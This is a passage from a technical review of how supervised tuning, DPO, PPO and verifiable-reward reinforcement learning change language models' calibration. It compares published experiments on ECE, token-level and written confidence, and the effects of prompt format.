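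The formula for the optimum does not predict overconfidence by itself. If the four answer letters on an exam question all have the same reward, the optimum leaves their relative probabilities exactly as the SFT model had them. Sharpening requires the rewards to differ, but the differences can be small if β is small. An accidental reward gap of 0.2 between two letters multiplies their odds by about 7 when β is 0.1, and by nearly 500 million when β is 0.01.

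Such accidents are probably not the whole explanation. They would often favor a letter that the SFT model had ranked lower, which would reduce accuracy, but the accuracy of the Tulu models on MMLU rose slightly between the SFT and DPO stages. Training seems more likely to have mostly increased the model's confidence in answers it already favored, perhaps by making its logits larger in general, which is also one guess at how SFT sharpens probabilities. Neither the RLHF optimum nor the DPO loss requires this, so it would be a side effect of how a neural network generalizes from the pairs it was trained on.

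Xiao and colleagues support the claim by noting that their preference-trained models are badly calibrated on exam questions and that Tulu's ECE changes from stage to stage. Both facts fit the explanation, but they would also fit others. A direct test would measure collapse on unseen preference pairs and check whether the models that collapse most are also the most overconfident about answer letters.

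In their results, the three DPO models give the preferred response in an UltraFeedback pair a higher probability than the rejected one in 71% to 75% of pairs, while Vicuna does so in only 23%. Yet Vicuna's answer-letter probabilities on the exam questions are also badly calibrated, so preference collapse can be at most one of several causes of overconfidence.

### Changing β and the preference data

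Experiments that change only the preference objective are better evidence because they keep the starting model and data the same. The simplest such experiment varies β. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs at three values of β and tested each model on their 22,267 factual questions.

| | First-token logit margin | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
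| Before DPO | 3.609 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| DPO, β = 0.20 | 3.785 | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| DPO, β = 0.10 | 3.902 | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 4.071 | 46.8% | 0.389 |

A smaller β gave wider margins and a higher ECE, as the theory predicts. Cutting β from 0.20 to 0.05 should quadruple the optimal change in log odds, but the logit margin grew only 2.6 times as much (by 0.46 instead of 0.18). This doesn't count heavily against the theory, because one epoch on 3,000 pairs probably leaves the model far from the optimum. Lost accuracy also raised ECE, and it explains a little under a third of the increase at each setting if the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

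The starting model was already badly overconfident, so these runs measure the effect of further DPO on a miscalibrated model, not the effect of DPO on a fresh SFT model.

The same team repeated the run at β = 0.1 with 3,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Contested preferences should lead to smaller margins, and the logit margin rose by 0.06, compared with 0.29 for UltraFeedback. ECE rose by 0.005 instead of 0.020. Huang and colleagues also found the HH-RLHF pairs harder to fit. But confident errors increased more with HH-RLHF, from 1,615 to 1,718, than with UltraFeedback, where they rose only to 1,630. The two datasets differ in much more than noise, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

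### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues test their diagnosis by giving the two jobs of the KL term separate weights. The KL divergence equals the cross-entropy between π and π<sub>ref</sub> minus the entropy of π. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where *H*(π) is the entropy and *H*(π, π<sub>ref</sub>) the cross-entropy. Setting α = β gives back ordinary RLHF. The optimum is

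$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\alpha\bigr),$$

which is the ordinary optimum with every probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses, and Slocum and colleagues call it the global temperature. In the example with a 60% preference, β = 0.1 and an even start, a global temperature of 2 lowers the probability of answer 1 from about 98% to 88%. Setting α = 1 brings it back to 60%.

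They also derived a version of the DPO loss with the same optimum, and used it to train models from Zephyr's SFT checkpoint on UltraFeedback for one epoch, with LoRA and β = 0.1. They measured calibration on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, from the probabilities of the letters A to D. Ordinary DPO, which has a global temperature of 1, was less calibrated than the SFT model. Higher global temperatures gave consistently lower ECE, which soon fell below the SFT model's, with about the same accuracy as DPO. The paper charts these results without printing the values, so the size of the improvement is hard to state.

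This is the best available evidence that collapse between responses also affects answer letters. The models shared a starting point and training pairs, and differed only in how strongly the objective favored varied responses. Changing that strength during training on whole responses changed calibration on single letters in the direction the theory predicts. Ordinary DPO also has a positive Δ<sub>pref</sub> relative to the SFT model on both benchmarks. That comparison is within a single lineage and uses a β ten times higher than Zephyr's recipe, which presumably makes the training milder.

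Soft Preference Learning may have removed some overconfidence that DPO didn't cause, because its exponent β/α applies to the SFT model's probabilities as well as to the rewards. Suppose the SFT model gives one letter odds of 9 to 1 over another, and both have the same reward. Ordinary DPO should leave those odds unchanged, but a global temperature of 2 reduces them to 3 to 1. When ECE falls below the SFT model's, the method may be undoing sharpening from SFT.

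Flattening can also make a model less accurate on a single attempt. Slocum and colleagues sampled solutions to 200 school math problems from GSM8K and grouped the problems by difficulty. With one attempt at each medium problem, DPO was right 9.0% of the time and Soft Preference Learning 5.2% at a global temperature of 1.2. With 128 attempts at each hard problem, DPO found at least one right answer for 48.8% of problems, compared with 58.3% at a global temperature of 1.1. A sharp model is more useful if it gets only one try, which is a reason for developers to accept some collapse. The multiple-choice results don't show this loss of accuracy, because flattening the probabilities evenly leaves the top letter unchanged.

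### A ceiling on the margin

Huang and colleagues' remedy follows from their theorem. Their bounded version of DPO replaces βΔ in the loss with the smaller of βΔ and a ceiling:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\, M_{\max})\bigr), \qquad M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\!\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln |V|}\right).$$

Here *H*<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model's first-token entropy, |*V*| is the size of its vocabulary, and *M*₀ and γ are constants set to 3.8 and 1. Once a pair's βΔ passes the ceiling, the loss on that pair is constant, so the pair stops influencing training. A ceiling of 3.8 is the βΔ that matches 97.8% agreement among judges, since σ(3.8) = 0.978. This limit is loose because at β = 0.1 it still allows Δ to reach 38, and a model at the ceiling would show extreme preference collapse.

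The formula lowers the ceiling when the reference model is uncertain, but a trial on 2,000 questions suggests that this refinement matters little. ECE was 0.332 before training, 0.360 after standard DPO, 0.343 with a fixed ceiling, and between 0.336 and 0.345 with ceilings that depended on entropy.

The main comparison trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for ten epochs with each version. The table also includes average confidence, calculated from accuracy and ECE on the assumption that the model was overconfident at every confidence level.

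| Epoch | Accuracy, standard | ECE, standard | Implied confidence, standard | Accuracy, bounded | ECE, bounded | Implied confidence, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 0.282 | 0.758 | 47.6% | 0.279 | 0.755 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 0.354 | 0.812 | 47.5% | 0.298 | 0.773 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 0.391 | 0.829 | 47.6% | 0.332 | 0.808 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 0.410 | 0.839 | 47.6% | 0.363 | 0.839 |

The ceiling kept the first-token logit margin at about 3.8, while standard DPO let it grow to 4.51. After ten epochs, the model made 1,480 confident errors with the ceiling and 2,137 without it, compared with 1,615 before training. These results support the view that letting the margin grow without limit pushes some wrong answers to near certainty.

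The results for ECE are less favorable to the theory. After ten epochs, the bounded model's ECE was lower than the standard model's by 0.047, and its accuracy was higher by 4.7 percentage points. Its average confidence was therefore the same, and its whole advantage in ECE came from higher accuracy. The ceiling lowered confidence by about 0.04 after five epochs, but that gap had closed by the end of training. The bounded model's ECE also rose by 0.084 over the ten epochs although its accuracy and first-token margin hardly changed, which is odd if the first-token margin drives overconfidence.

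The first-epoch figures may be wrong. In the β experiment, the same standard DPO model after one epoch at β = 0.1 has the same 1,630 confident errors but an ECE of 0.377 instead of 0.282, and the bounded version has an ECE of 0.362 instead of 0.279. If the higher figures are right, the bounded model's ECE stayed flat for ten epochs, as the theory predicts, and standard DPO's rose by only 0.033. Standard DPO's accuracy fell by more than that, so its average confidence would not have risen after the first epoch. On either set of figures, much of the ceiling's long-run benefit was that it preserved accuracy.

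## What does reinforcement learning add, with reward models or with checkable answers?

In theory, PPO and DPO have the same optimum, but DPO learns from a fixed set of response pairs, while PPO trains on the model's own responses, scored by a reward model. RLVR also trains on the model's own responses, but typically scores them 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

This kind of reward gives no credit for appropriate uncertainty. Suppose the model can tell only that, on some type of question, option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. If it answers A with probability π, its expected reward is 0.7π + 0.3(1 − π), which is 0.58 when π is 0.7 and 0.70 when π is 1. Expected reward rises linearly with π, so always answering A is the best policy, whereas log loss is lowest at π = 0.7. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, like the KL term in RLHF, would keep π below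 1. But in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues omitted that penalty from their main RLVR runs because, they write, this has become common practice.

Reward models give graded scores, so this argument doesn't carry over exactly to PPO. Those scores can also depend on things other than correctness, such as how confident a response sounds.

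### PPO and the confidence a model writes down

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this for verbalized confidence, the figure a model writes after its answer. They did not measure the probability of the answer itself, so their results are only indirect evidence about token-level confidence.

One study compared two pairs of released models: Llama 3 8B after SFT and after PPO, and Tulu 2 7B after SFT and after DPO. Each model answered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models used a wide range of ratings, while the preference-trained models mostly gave ratings near 10.

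To look for a cause, the team used RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They made two copies of a response, added a random confidence of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other, and scored both with reward models. The confident copy consistently scored higher, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. This held for a reward model built for PPO and for the Tulu 2 DPO model, which can serve as a reward model because DPO implies a reward for every response.

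Leng and colleagues then ran PPO on SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 20,480 prompts. The first run was ordinary PPO. The second used the same reward model but added a request for a confidence figure to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. Two further runs, PPO-M and PPO-C, used the same kind of prompts but were designed to remove the bias. The table gives ECE for Llama 3 when it answered without reasoning first.

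| Llama 3 8B, written confidence | SFT | PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| MMLU, four professional subjects | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
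| GSM8K (school math) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO degraded calibration compared with SFT, but Llama 3's ECE improved in nine of twelve comparisons (six test sets, each with and without reasoning). When Mistral answered directly, its ECE worsened on five of the six sets, but by at most 0.017.

The conflict between this table and the charts of written ratings comes from changes in accuracy. If we estimate Llama 3's average written confidence as accuracy plus ECE, which assumes overconfidence at every level, it rose with PPO in all twelve comparisons, by 0.002 to 0.023. Accuracy also rose in ten of them, usually by more. On CommonsenseQA with direct answers, estimated confidence rose from 0.926 to 0.937 and accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4%. PPO made the model write higher confidence figures, but the SFT model's figures were already so high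 that they had little room to rise.

The run with confidence prompts is better evidence about the reward model because PPO could act on the written confidence directly. By the same estimate, Llama 3's average confidence was between 0.988 and 1.000 on all six sets. Its confidence also stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was between 0.50 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. PPO-M differs from this run only in its reward model, so the gap between those two columns is a fair measure of how much the bias matters.

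For PPO-M, the team trained the existing reward model further on pairs with added confidence figures. It learned to score a preferred response higher when the figure was high and a rejected response higher when the figure was low. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects its score:

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where *r̂* is the score of the response with its confidence figure removed, *r̄* is a running average of recent scores, and *s* is the written confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. A response with a score of 2 then earns 2.8 if it comes with a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 with a confidence of 0.1. A response with a score of 0 earns −0.8 and 0.8.

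Both methods lowered ECE on all six sets, but neither objective rewards calibrated confidence. In the PPO-C formula, the reward is linear in *s*, so the confidence that maximizes it is always 0 or 1, even when the model has a 70% chance of being right. The formula also compares scores from the reward model, which need not track correctness. AUROC for Llama 3's direct answers stayed between 0.49 and 0.61, about where it was after SFT. The methods mostly taught the model to state lower confidence, without making it much better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, where the model got 10% to 12% of its direct answers right, ECE stayed above 0.80.

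The DPO test used a Mistral 7B SFT model and a released DPO model trained from it. After DPO, written-confidence ECE rose in six of twelve comparisons and fell in the other six, and the largest rise was 0.019.

None of this shows what happens to the probability the model assigns to an answer letter. The reward model scores the text, including the written confidence figure, without access to the probabilities behind it. A bias toward confident wording can therefore raise a written "7" to "10" while the probability of the answer stays the same.

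### RLVR and the last token

Yaldiz and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the decision, such as the letter B or the word "Unsafe". They further trained Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on two kinds of decision, using 500 examples for each. For multiple-choice questions, they trained on CommonsenseQA and used OpenBookQA as the unseen test. For labeling messages as safe or unsafe, they trained on a dataset from OpenAI and used XSTest as the unseen test.

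The reinforcement learning method was GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and raises or lowers each one's probability depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. The SFT runs used log loss on the correct label alone. They differ considerably from supervised instruction tuning because the loss acts directly on the probability used in the test.

| Qwen3 1.7B | Accuracy: start / SFT / GRPO | ECE: start / SFT / GRPO |
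|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 67.5% / 68.6% / 73.7% | 0.299 / 0.074 / 0.244 |
| OpenBookQA (unseen) | 78.8% / 79.2% / 86.2% | 0.190 / 0.046 / 0.115 |
| OpenAI moderation | 82.2% / 83.7% / 87.8% | 0.162 / 0.035 / 0.122 |
| XSTest (unseen) | 74.9% / 76.0% / 79.8% | 0.230 / 0.119 / 0.202 |

GRPO lowered ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test, though always by less than SFT did. According to the paper, most of the drop came from better accuracy. By the same estimate as earlier, the smallest model's average confidence on CommonsenseQA was about 0.97 before GRPO and 0.98 after.

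The comparison with SFT has two weaknesses. The GRPO models reasoned before deciding and the SFT models did not, so they differ in more than their training objective. For each method, the team also chose the checkpoint that did best on the test set, which makes both methods look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

Two experiments traced the high confidence to the reasoning. In the first, the researchers sampled 64 responses to each training question from the models as released, before any GRPO. Whether the decision was right or wrong, the decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 97.6% to 99.9% of responses on CommonsenseQA and in 94.6% to 99.8% on the moderation data.

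In the second experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues took a question the model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different label. The model switched to the other label in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset, and its probability for the new label was again close to 1. They conclude that the decision token only copies the conclusion of the reasoning and doesn't reflect a separate judgment of whether that conclusion is right.

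This changes what a reading of 0.99 means. The model's overall probability of an answer *a* to a question *x* is a sum over all the chains of reasoning *r* it might write:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

Suppose that 40 of 64 responses reason their way to A and 24 to B, and each gives its final answer a probability of 0.99. The model's overall probability of A is then about 0.62, but the probability at the decision token is 0.99 every time. That probability doesn't reflect the model's uncertainty because the uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning it samples. The measure used by Nakkiran and colleagues, the share of sampled answers that agree, would reflect it. Part of the error that Yaldiz and colleagues report therefore comes from measuring the probability after the reasoning, and their figures are not comparable with those from studies that measure the probability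 of the answer letter straight after the question.

They also argue that RLVR could not have fixed the problem, because the models produced almost no responses with a moderate decision-token probability for GRPO to reinforce. That may be true, but a reward for correctness alone would not have favored such responses anyway, because its expected value rises linearly with the probability of the better option. The researchers similarly note that if the decision token's probability began at a well-calibrated 0.7, each rewarded response would push it higher.

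Restoring the KL penalty made little difference. With a weight of 0.05, the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.231, compared with 0.244 without the penalty. This fits their diagnosis, since the penalty ties the model to a starting point that was already overconfident.

The paper's remedy replaces the GRPO loss on the decision token with a log loss. When the decision is right, the target gives that label probability 1, and when it is wrong, the target is an even split over all the options. ECE was lower than with plain GRPO in all twelve combinations, and the smallest model's ECE fell from 0.244 to 0.160 on CommonsenseQA. The targets still lean toward overconfidence. For reasoning that leads to the correct choice among five options 70% of the time, the average target for the chosen label is 0.7 + 0.3/5 = 0.76.

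### Different objectives on the same data

*Know When You're Wrong*, from another team at Amazon, removes one of these confounds by using the same training questions for SFT, GRPO and DPO. On classification tasks such as CommonsenseQA, confidence is the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all labels. On free-form tasks, the researchers ask the model whether its answer is correct, and confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The table gives averages over the seven benchmarks.

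| Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE compared with the starting model, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper concludes against both methods. They look harmful only in comparison with SFT, which trained directly on the labels that the tests required.

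Both methods again raised confidence, but they raised accuracy more. Average confidence on CommonsenseQA, calculated from the paper's ten confidence bins, rose from 0.979 to 0.990 with either method, while accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.2% with GRPO and 81.8% with DPO. On the free-form trivia questions, the GRPO model's confidence was mostly near 0 or 1. In the four tenths of answers with the lowest confidence, average confidence was near 0, although 14% to 30% of the answers in each tenth were right. In the top four tenths, average confidence was 1.000, and 79% to 96% of the answers in each tenth were right. The starting model's confidence was split similarly, but the jump from low to high came at a slightly different point.

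The DPO run is also weak evidence about ordinary preference optimization, because the rejected responses were randomly chosen wrong labels on the classification tasks and empty strings on the free-form ones. Training against empty strings teaches the model to prefer saying something over saying nothing, and human raters and GPT-4 don't supply comparisons of that kind.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, studied longer reasoning and harder mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same problems. SFT used correct solutions from a stronger model, and GRPO rewarded right answers. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the model wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's probabilities at each token. They tested the trained models on two years of the AIME competition, AMC 2023 and MATH500.

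The study's confidence measure averages −log *p* over the *k* most likely tokens at a position. It is larger when one token dominates and the others are improbable. Since it is not a probability, it has no calibration error, and the main results concern only how well it ranks problems and solutions. Confidences can all move toward their maximum without changing the ranking, so the study cannot show whether any of the methods made the model more overconfident.

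It does show where in a response the confidence is informative. The AUROC column measures whether the model's confidence before it starts to reason is higher for the problems it goes on to solve. The last two columns give accuracy when the model samples many solutions and the most common answer is taken as final, first among all the solutions and then among the 10% with the highest average confidence.

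| Qwen2.5 7B, average of four tests | AUROC before reasoning | Vote among all solutions | Vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| After SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| After GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| After OPD | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After GRPO, the model's confidence before reasoning was usually higher on problems that it then failed (AUROC 0.320). Once the solutions were complete, however, the GRPO model was the only one of the three trained models whose confidence helped to identify good ones. On AIME 2024, its confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong solutions at the start and diverged after the model had settled on an approach.

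Li and colleagues average confidence over every token of a solution, while Yaldiz and colleagues use only the last token, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that the decision token carries no information. If the model's doubt shows in its reasoning steps, only the average will capture it. The differences between methods are less certain than they appear in the table, because each year's AIME set has only 30 problems and each test counts equally in the averages.

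### What the supervised stage passes on

The Qwen3 models were about as confident after GRPO as before, and the same may be true of other starting points. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied this directly, again with written confidence. The study sampled ten responses per question from three released models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) on a set of math problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and the models also gave high confidence for wrong answers.

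They then trained Qwen3-8B with a method called RLCR, whose reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the written confidence. Unlike a reward for correctness alone, this one is highest on average when *c* equals the chance of being right. ECE did fall, but AUROC did not improve, and the model kept writing the same few high values. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard math test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

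The explanation lies in how reinforcement learning collects its evidence. It learns only from what the model samples, so a figure that the model almost never writes almost never earns a reward. For a choice among several values, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the logit of value *i* is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where π<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of writing that value, *u<sub>i</sub>* its expected reward and *J* the current average reward. Suppose the model is right half the time and chooses between writing 0.95 and 0.5. The better choice is 0.5. If the model writes 0.5 with a probability of only 0.01, the push toward it is about 0.002. If it writes either figure half the time, the push is about 0.05, or 25 times as strong.

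The CalibSFT method therefore adds a supervised stage before reinforcement learning to spread out the confidence figures the model writes. For each question, it samples 50 responses from the model. The target confidence for a response is halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and 1 if that response was right or 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 were right, the right responses get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3, so the average over all 50 is the correct 0.6. The training set has equal numbers of examples for each target value, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning of only the right responses.

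| Qwen3-8B, ECE of written confidence | Eight math tests | Eight general tests (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| RLVR | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 |

Wang and colleagues found that RLCR with the same reward produced a much better calibrated model when it started from the CalibSFT model. The four other confidence-aware methods they tried also improved, to varying degrees. The confidence a model learned in the supervised stage evidently persisted through reinforcement learning, even when the reward favored calibration. They also report that CalibSFT improves calibration when they read confidence from token probabilities instead.

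The experiment doesn't show that ordinary SFT is the source of the high figures in released models. Those models had been through a full post-training pipeline before the researchers sampled from them, and CalibSFT trains on confidence figures, which instruction data seldom contain. But the derivative above holds for any choice among tokens, including answer letters. If SFT leaves an alternative answer with a probability of 0.01, reinforcement learning will rarely sample that answer and so will have few chances to raise its probability. Sharpening from SFT could therefore persist through PPO or GRPO, though Wang and colleagues did not test that.

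Their RLVR row also shows the clearest sign of harm on unseen tasks. The training problems were all mathematical, and accuracy on the general tests fell slightly, from 45.4% to 43.9%. By the same estimate as before, average written confidence rose by about 0.03, which accounts for about two thirds of the rise in ECE. In the experiments of Yaldiz and colleagues, the unseen tests had the same form as the training questions and accuracy on them rose, which masked a similar rise in confidence.

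### PPO, DPO and RLVR compared

Far fewer results remain once the question narrows to token probabilities and to error added after SFT.

| | Added error after SFT | No added error after SFT | Cannot say |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | | Zhu and colleagues | Leng and colleagues (written confidence) |
| DPO | Slocum and colleagues; Huang and colleagues (Tulu 3) | | *Know When You're Wrong* (starting model already trained with GRPO) |
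| RLVR | Huang and colleagues (Tulu 3, after DPO) | | Yaldiz and colleagues; *Know When You're Wrong*; Li and colleagues; Wang and colleagues |

The evidence of harm to calibration is strongest for DPO, since Slocum and colleagues found higher ECE after DPO than in the SFT checkpoint it started from. Zhu and colleagues found no added error after PPO, but they trained lightly, and a light run can stop far short of the optimum that PPO shares with DPO. PPO could therefore still harm calibration about as much as DPO when developers apply it at full strength.

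The Tulu 3 ladder applied RLVR after DPO, so it doesn't show how RLVR would affect a model that had only been through SFT. The Qwen3 experiments don't show this either, because their starting models already had an average confidence of about 0.98 on CommonsenseQA. GRPO could have raised that confidence by at most about 0.02, so any larger gain in accuracy was bound to lower ECE.

A fairer test would run GRPO from a well-calibrated SFT checkpoint and record both the probability of the answer before any reasoning and the share of sampled responses that agree on it. Yaldiz and colleagues expect RLVR to make such a model overconfident too, but they left the experiment for later, citing legal and computational constraints.

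## Why do the studies disagree?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to calibration to supervised instruction tuning (SFT) and found no added harm from PPO, while the Tulu 3 ladder and the experiments of Slocum and colleagues show that DPO adds a good deal. Some of this disagreement is real, because training recipes differ in how much they harm calibration. But the studies also differ in which probability they measure, how they score it and what prompt they put around the question. Some of these choices change which stage appears responsible, even for the same models.

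### The metric and the read-out

*Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen models on five multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Oh and Hwang measured confidence by adding up the scores of all the tokens in an option's text, by taking only the lowest token score, and by using the option's letter. They introduced the second method because options often overlap. For example, four masses that differ only in their exponent share most of their tokens, and the lowest score puts more weight on the part that differs.

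With the summed scores, ECE fell after tuning for OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU, but classwise error rose or hardly changed in these cases. With the lowest-scoring token, classwise error fell by 1% to 6% for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on two of the benchmarks. With the letter, classwise error rose for every model on every benchmark. Oh and Hwang conclude that alignment consistently harms calibration if the analysis is strict enough.

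OLMo 7B had the largest relative increase in error on every benchmark and Qwen2 72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this difference mainly to the data and algorithms each developer used for alignment. That is plausible, but a relative increase also depends on the base model's error. A rise of 0.02 is a 100% increase if the base error was 0.02, but only 20% if it was 0.10. Every tuned model in the study had gone through its developer's full post-training, so the results can't show how much of the increase came from SFT and how much from preference optimization.

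For models that reason before they answer, the results also depend on when the experimenter measures confidence. Li and colleagues found that the confidence of models trained with GRPO was misleading before the reasoning and useful after it, and they argue against treating calibration as a single global property of a model. This mostly affects the evidence on RLVR, since the other studies usually measure confidence straight after the question.

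### Uncertainty about the format

The cases in which ECE falls have a likely explanation in He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*. Their Llama base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, were underconfident on MMLU when the prompt contained no solved examples and much better calibrated when it contained five. Without examples, the base models tended not to start a reply with an answer letter at all. He and colleagues therefore split the probability of a response *y* to a question *x* into two factors:

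$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x),$$

where *F* is the format of the response, such as starting directly with a letter. The first factor expresses uncertainty about the answer and the second uncertainty about the format.

The split matters because He and colleagues measure confidence as the letter's probability among all tokens, whereas Xiao and colleagues divide that probability by the total for the four letters. Take a base model that gives the top letter a probability of 0.42 and all four letters together 0.70. The format factor is the four-letter total, 0.70, and the answer factor is the top letter's share of it, 0.60. Suppose the model gets 60% of such questions right, SFT only teaches it to start with a letter, and DPO then raises the answer factor to 0.80 without changing any answers.

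| Invented example, 60% right | Confidence among all tokens | ECE | Confidence among the four letters | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0 |
| After SFT | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| After DPO | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

DPO adds 0.20 with either read-out, but SFT appears to improve calibration with one and have no effect with the other. A comparison of only the base and final models would therefore show a rise of 0.02 with the first read-out and 0.20 with the second. The choice of read-out can greatly change the measured effect of SFT, but it should matter much less for preference optimization, which starts from a model already trained on the format. The number of solved examples in the prompt has a similar effect. Oh and Hwang used none, while Zhu and colleagues used five for MMLU.

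### Two ladders in one study

He et al. also measured zero-shot confidence on MMLU questions after each training stage in two model series. One came from AlpacaFarm, a research project that trained the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT and then PPO, and the other was Zephyr. To reduce the effect of format, they ended the prompt with an open parenthesis so that the next token would normally be a letter.

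In the AlpacaFarm models, confidence rose during SFT and again during PPO, but in the Zephyr models it stayed the same during SFT and jumped during DPO. Zephyr's SFT model, which was built on Mistral, was the only tuned model in the study that kept its base model's calibration. The paper shows these results in charts, so the size of each step is uncertain, but the stages that raised confidence differed even though the method was the same. The most likely reason is a difference in the SFT stage. Zephyr's SFT model was trained with one pass over about 200,000 varied dialogues, while AlpacaFarm's, judging by the checkpoint's name, was trained on 10,000 examples, which the project generated in the same way as Alpaca's. The base models also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

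Confidence in answer letters did not change during Zephyr's SFT stage, which also suggests that much of the first-token entropy Huang and colleagues saw disappear at that stage was uncertainty about phrasing. Slocum and colleagues ran DPO from the same SFT checkpoint and also found that calibration on MMLU worsened. For these models, the evidence points mainly to DPO as the cause of worse calibration.

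To find out what in each stage harms calibration, He and colleagues trained Llama 1 7B with either SFT or DPO on an artificial multiple-choice task and controlled what the training could change. The model had to pick the option that contained a given English word.

| Training signal | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | loss on the opening parenthesis | both responses name the same letter, but only the preferred one starts with it |
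| Choice only | loss on the letter | both responses have the same format, but only the preferred one has the right letter |
| Mixed | loss on both | the responses differ in letter and format |

Training on format alone left accuracy, confidence and ECE on MMLU close to those of the base model given five examples in the prompt. Training on the choice, alone or mixed with format, made the model overconfident on MMLU, and DPO on the choice caused the most overconfidence. Format-only DPO raised accuracy on the artificial task from 70.3% to 95.8% without harming calibration on MMLU. Supervised tuning and preference optimization can therefore both cause overconfidence on unseen tasks, depending on whether they train the model's choice between answers.

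This seems to contradict Yaldiz and colleagues, whose SFT runs on answer labels improved calibration even on an unseen benchmark. The difference may come from how hard the training questions were. After SFT on the choice, the model got every question in the artificial task right, so log loss trained it to be certain, and that certainty carried over to MMLU. The Qwen3 model that Yaldiz and colleagues tuned on CommonsenseQA got only 69% of the test questions right, so certainty would have led to a high log loss on new questions of that kind. In *Know When You're Wrong*, SFT on real benchmark tasks also calibrated the model on those tasks. No experiment has tested this explanation by varying only the difficulty of the SFT questions.

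### How much comes from the chat template?

Studies usually give a tuned model its chat template (the markers around each turn) and a base model a plain prompt, so comparing them changes both the weights and the prompt. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separate the two effects by testing the tuned models both with the template and with a plain prompt. They used six pairs of base and tuned models and read confidence from the answer letters on MMLU.

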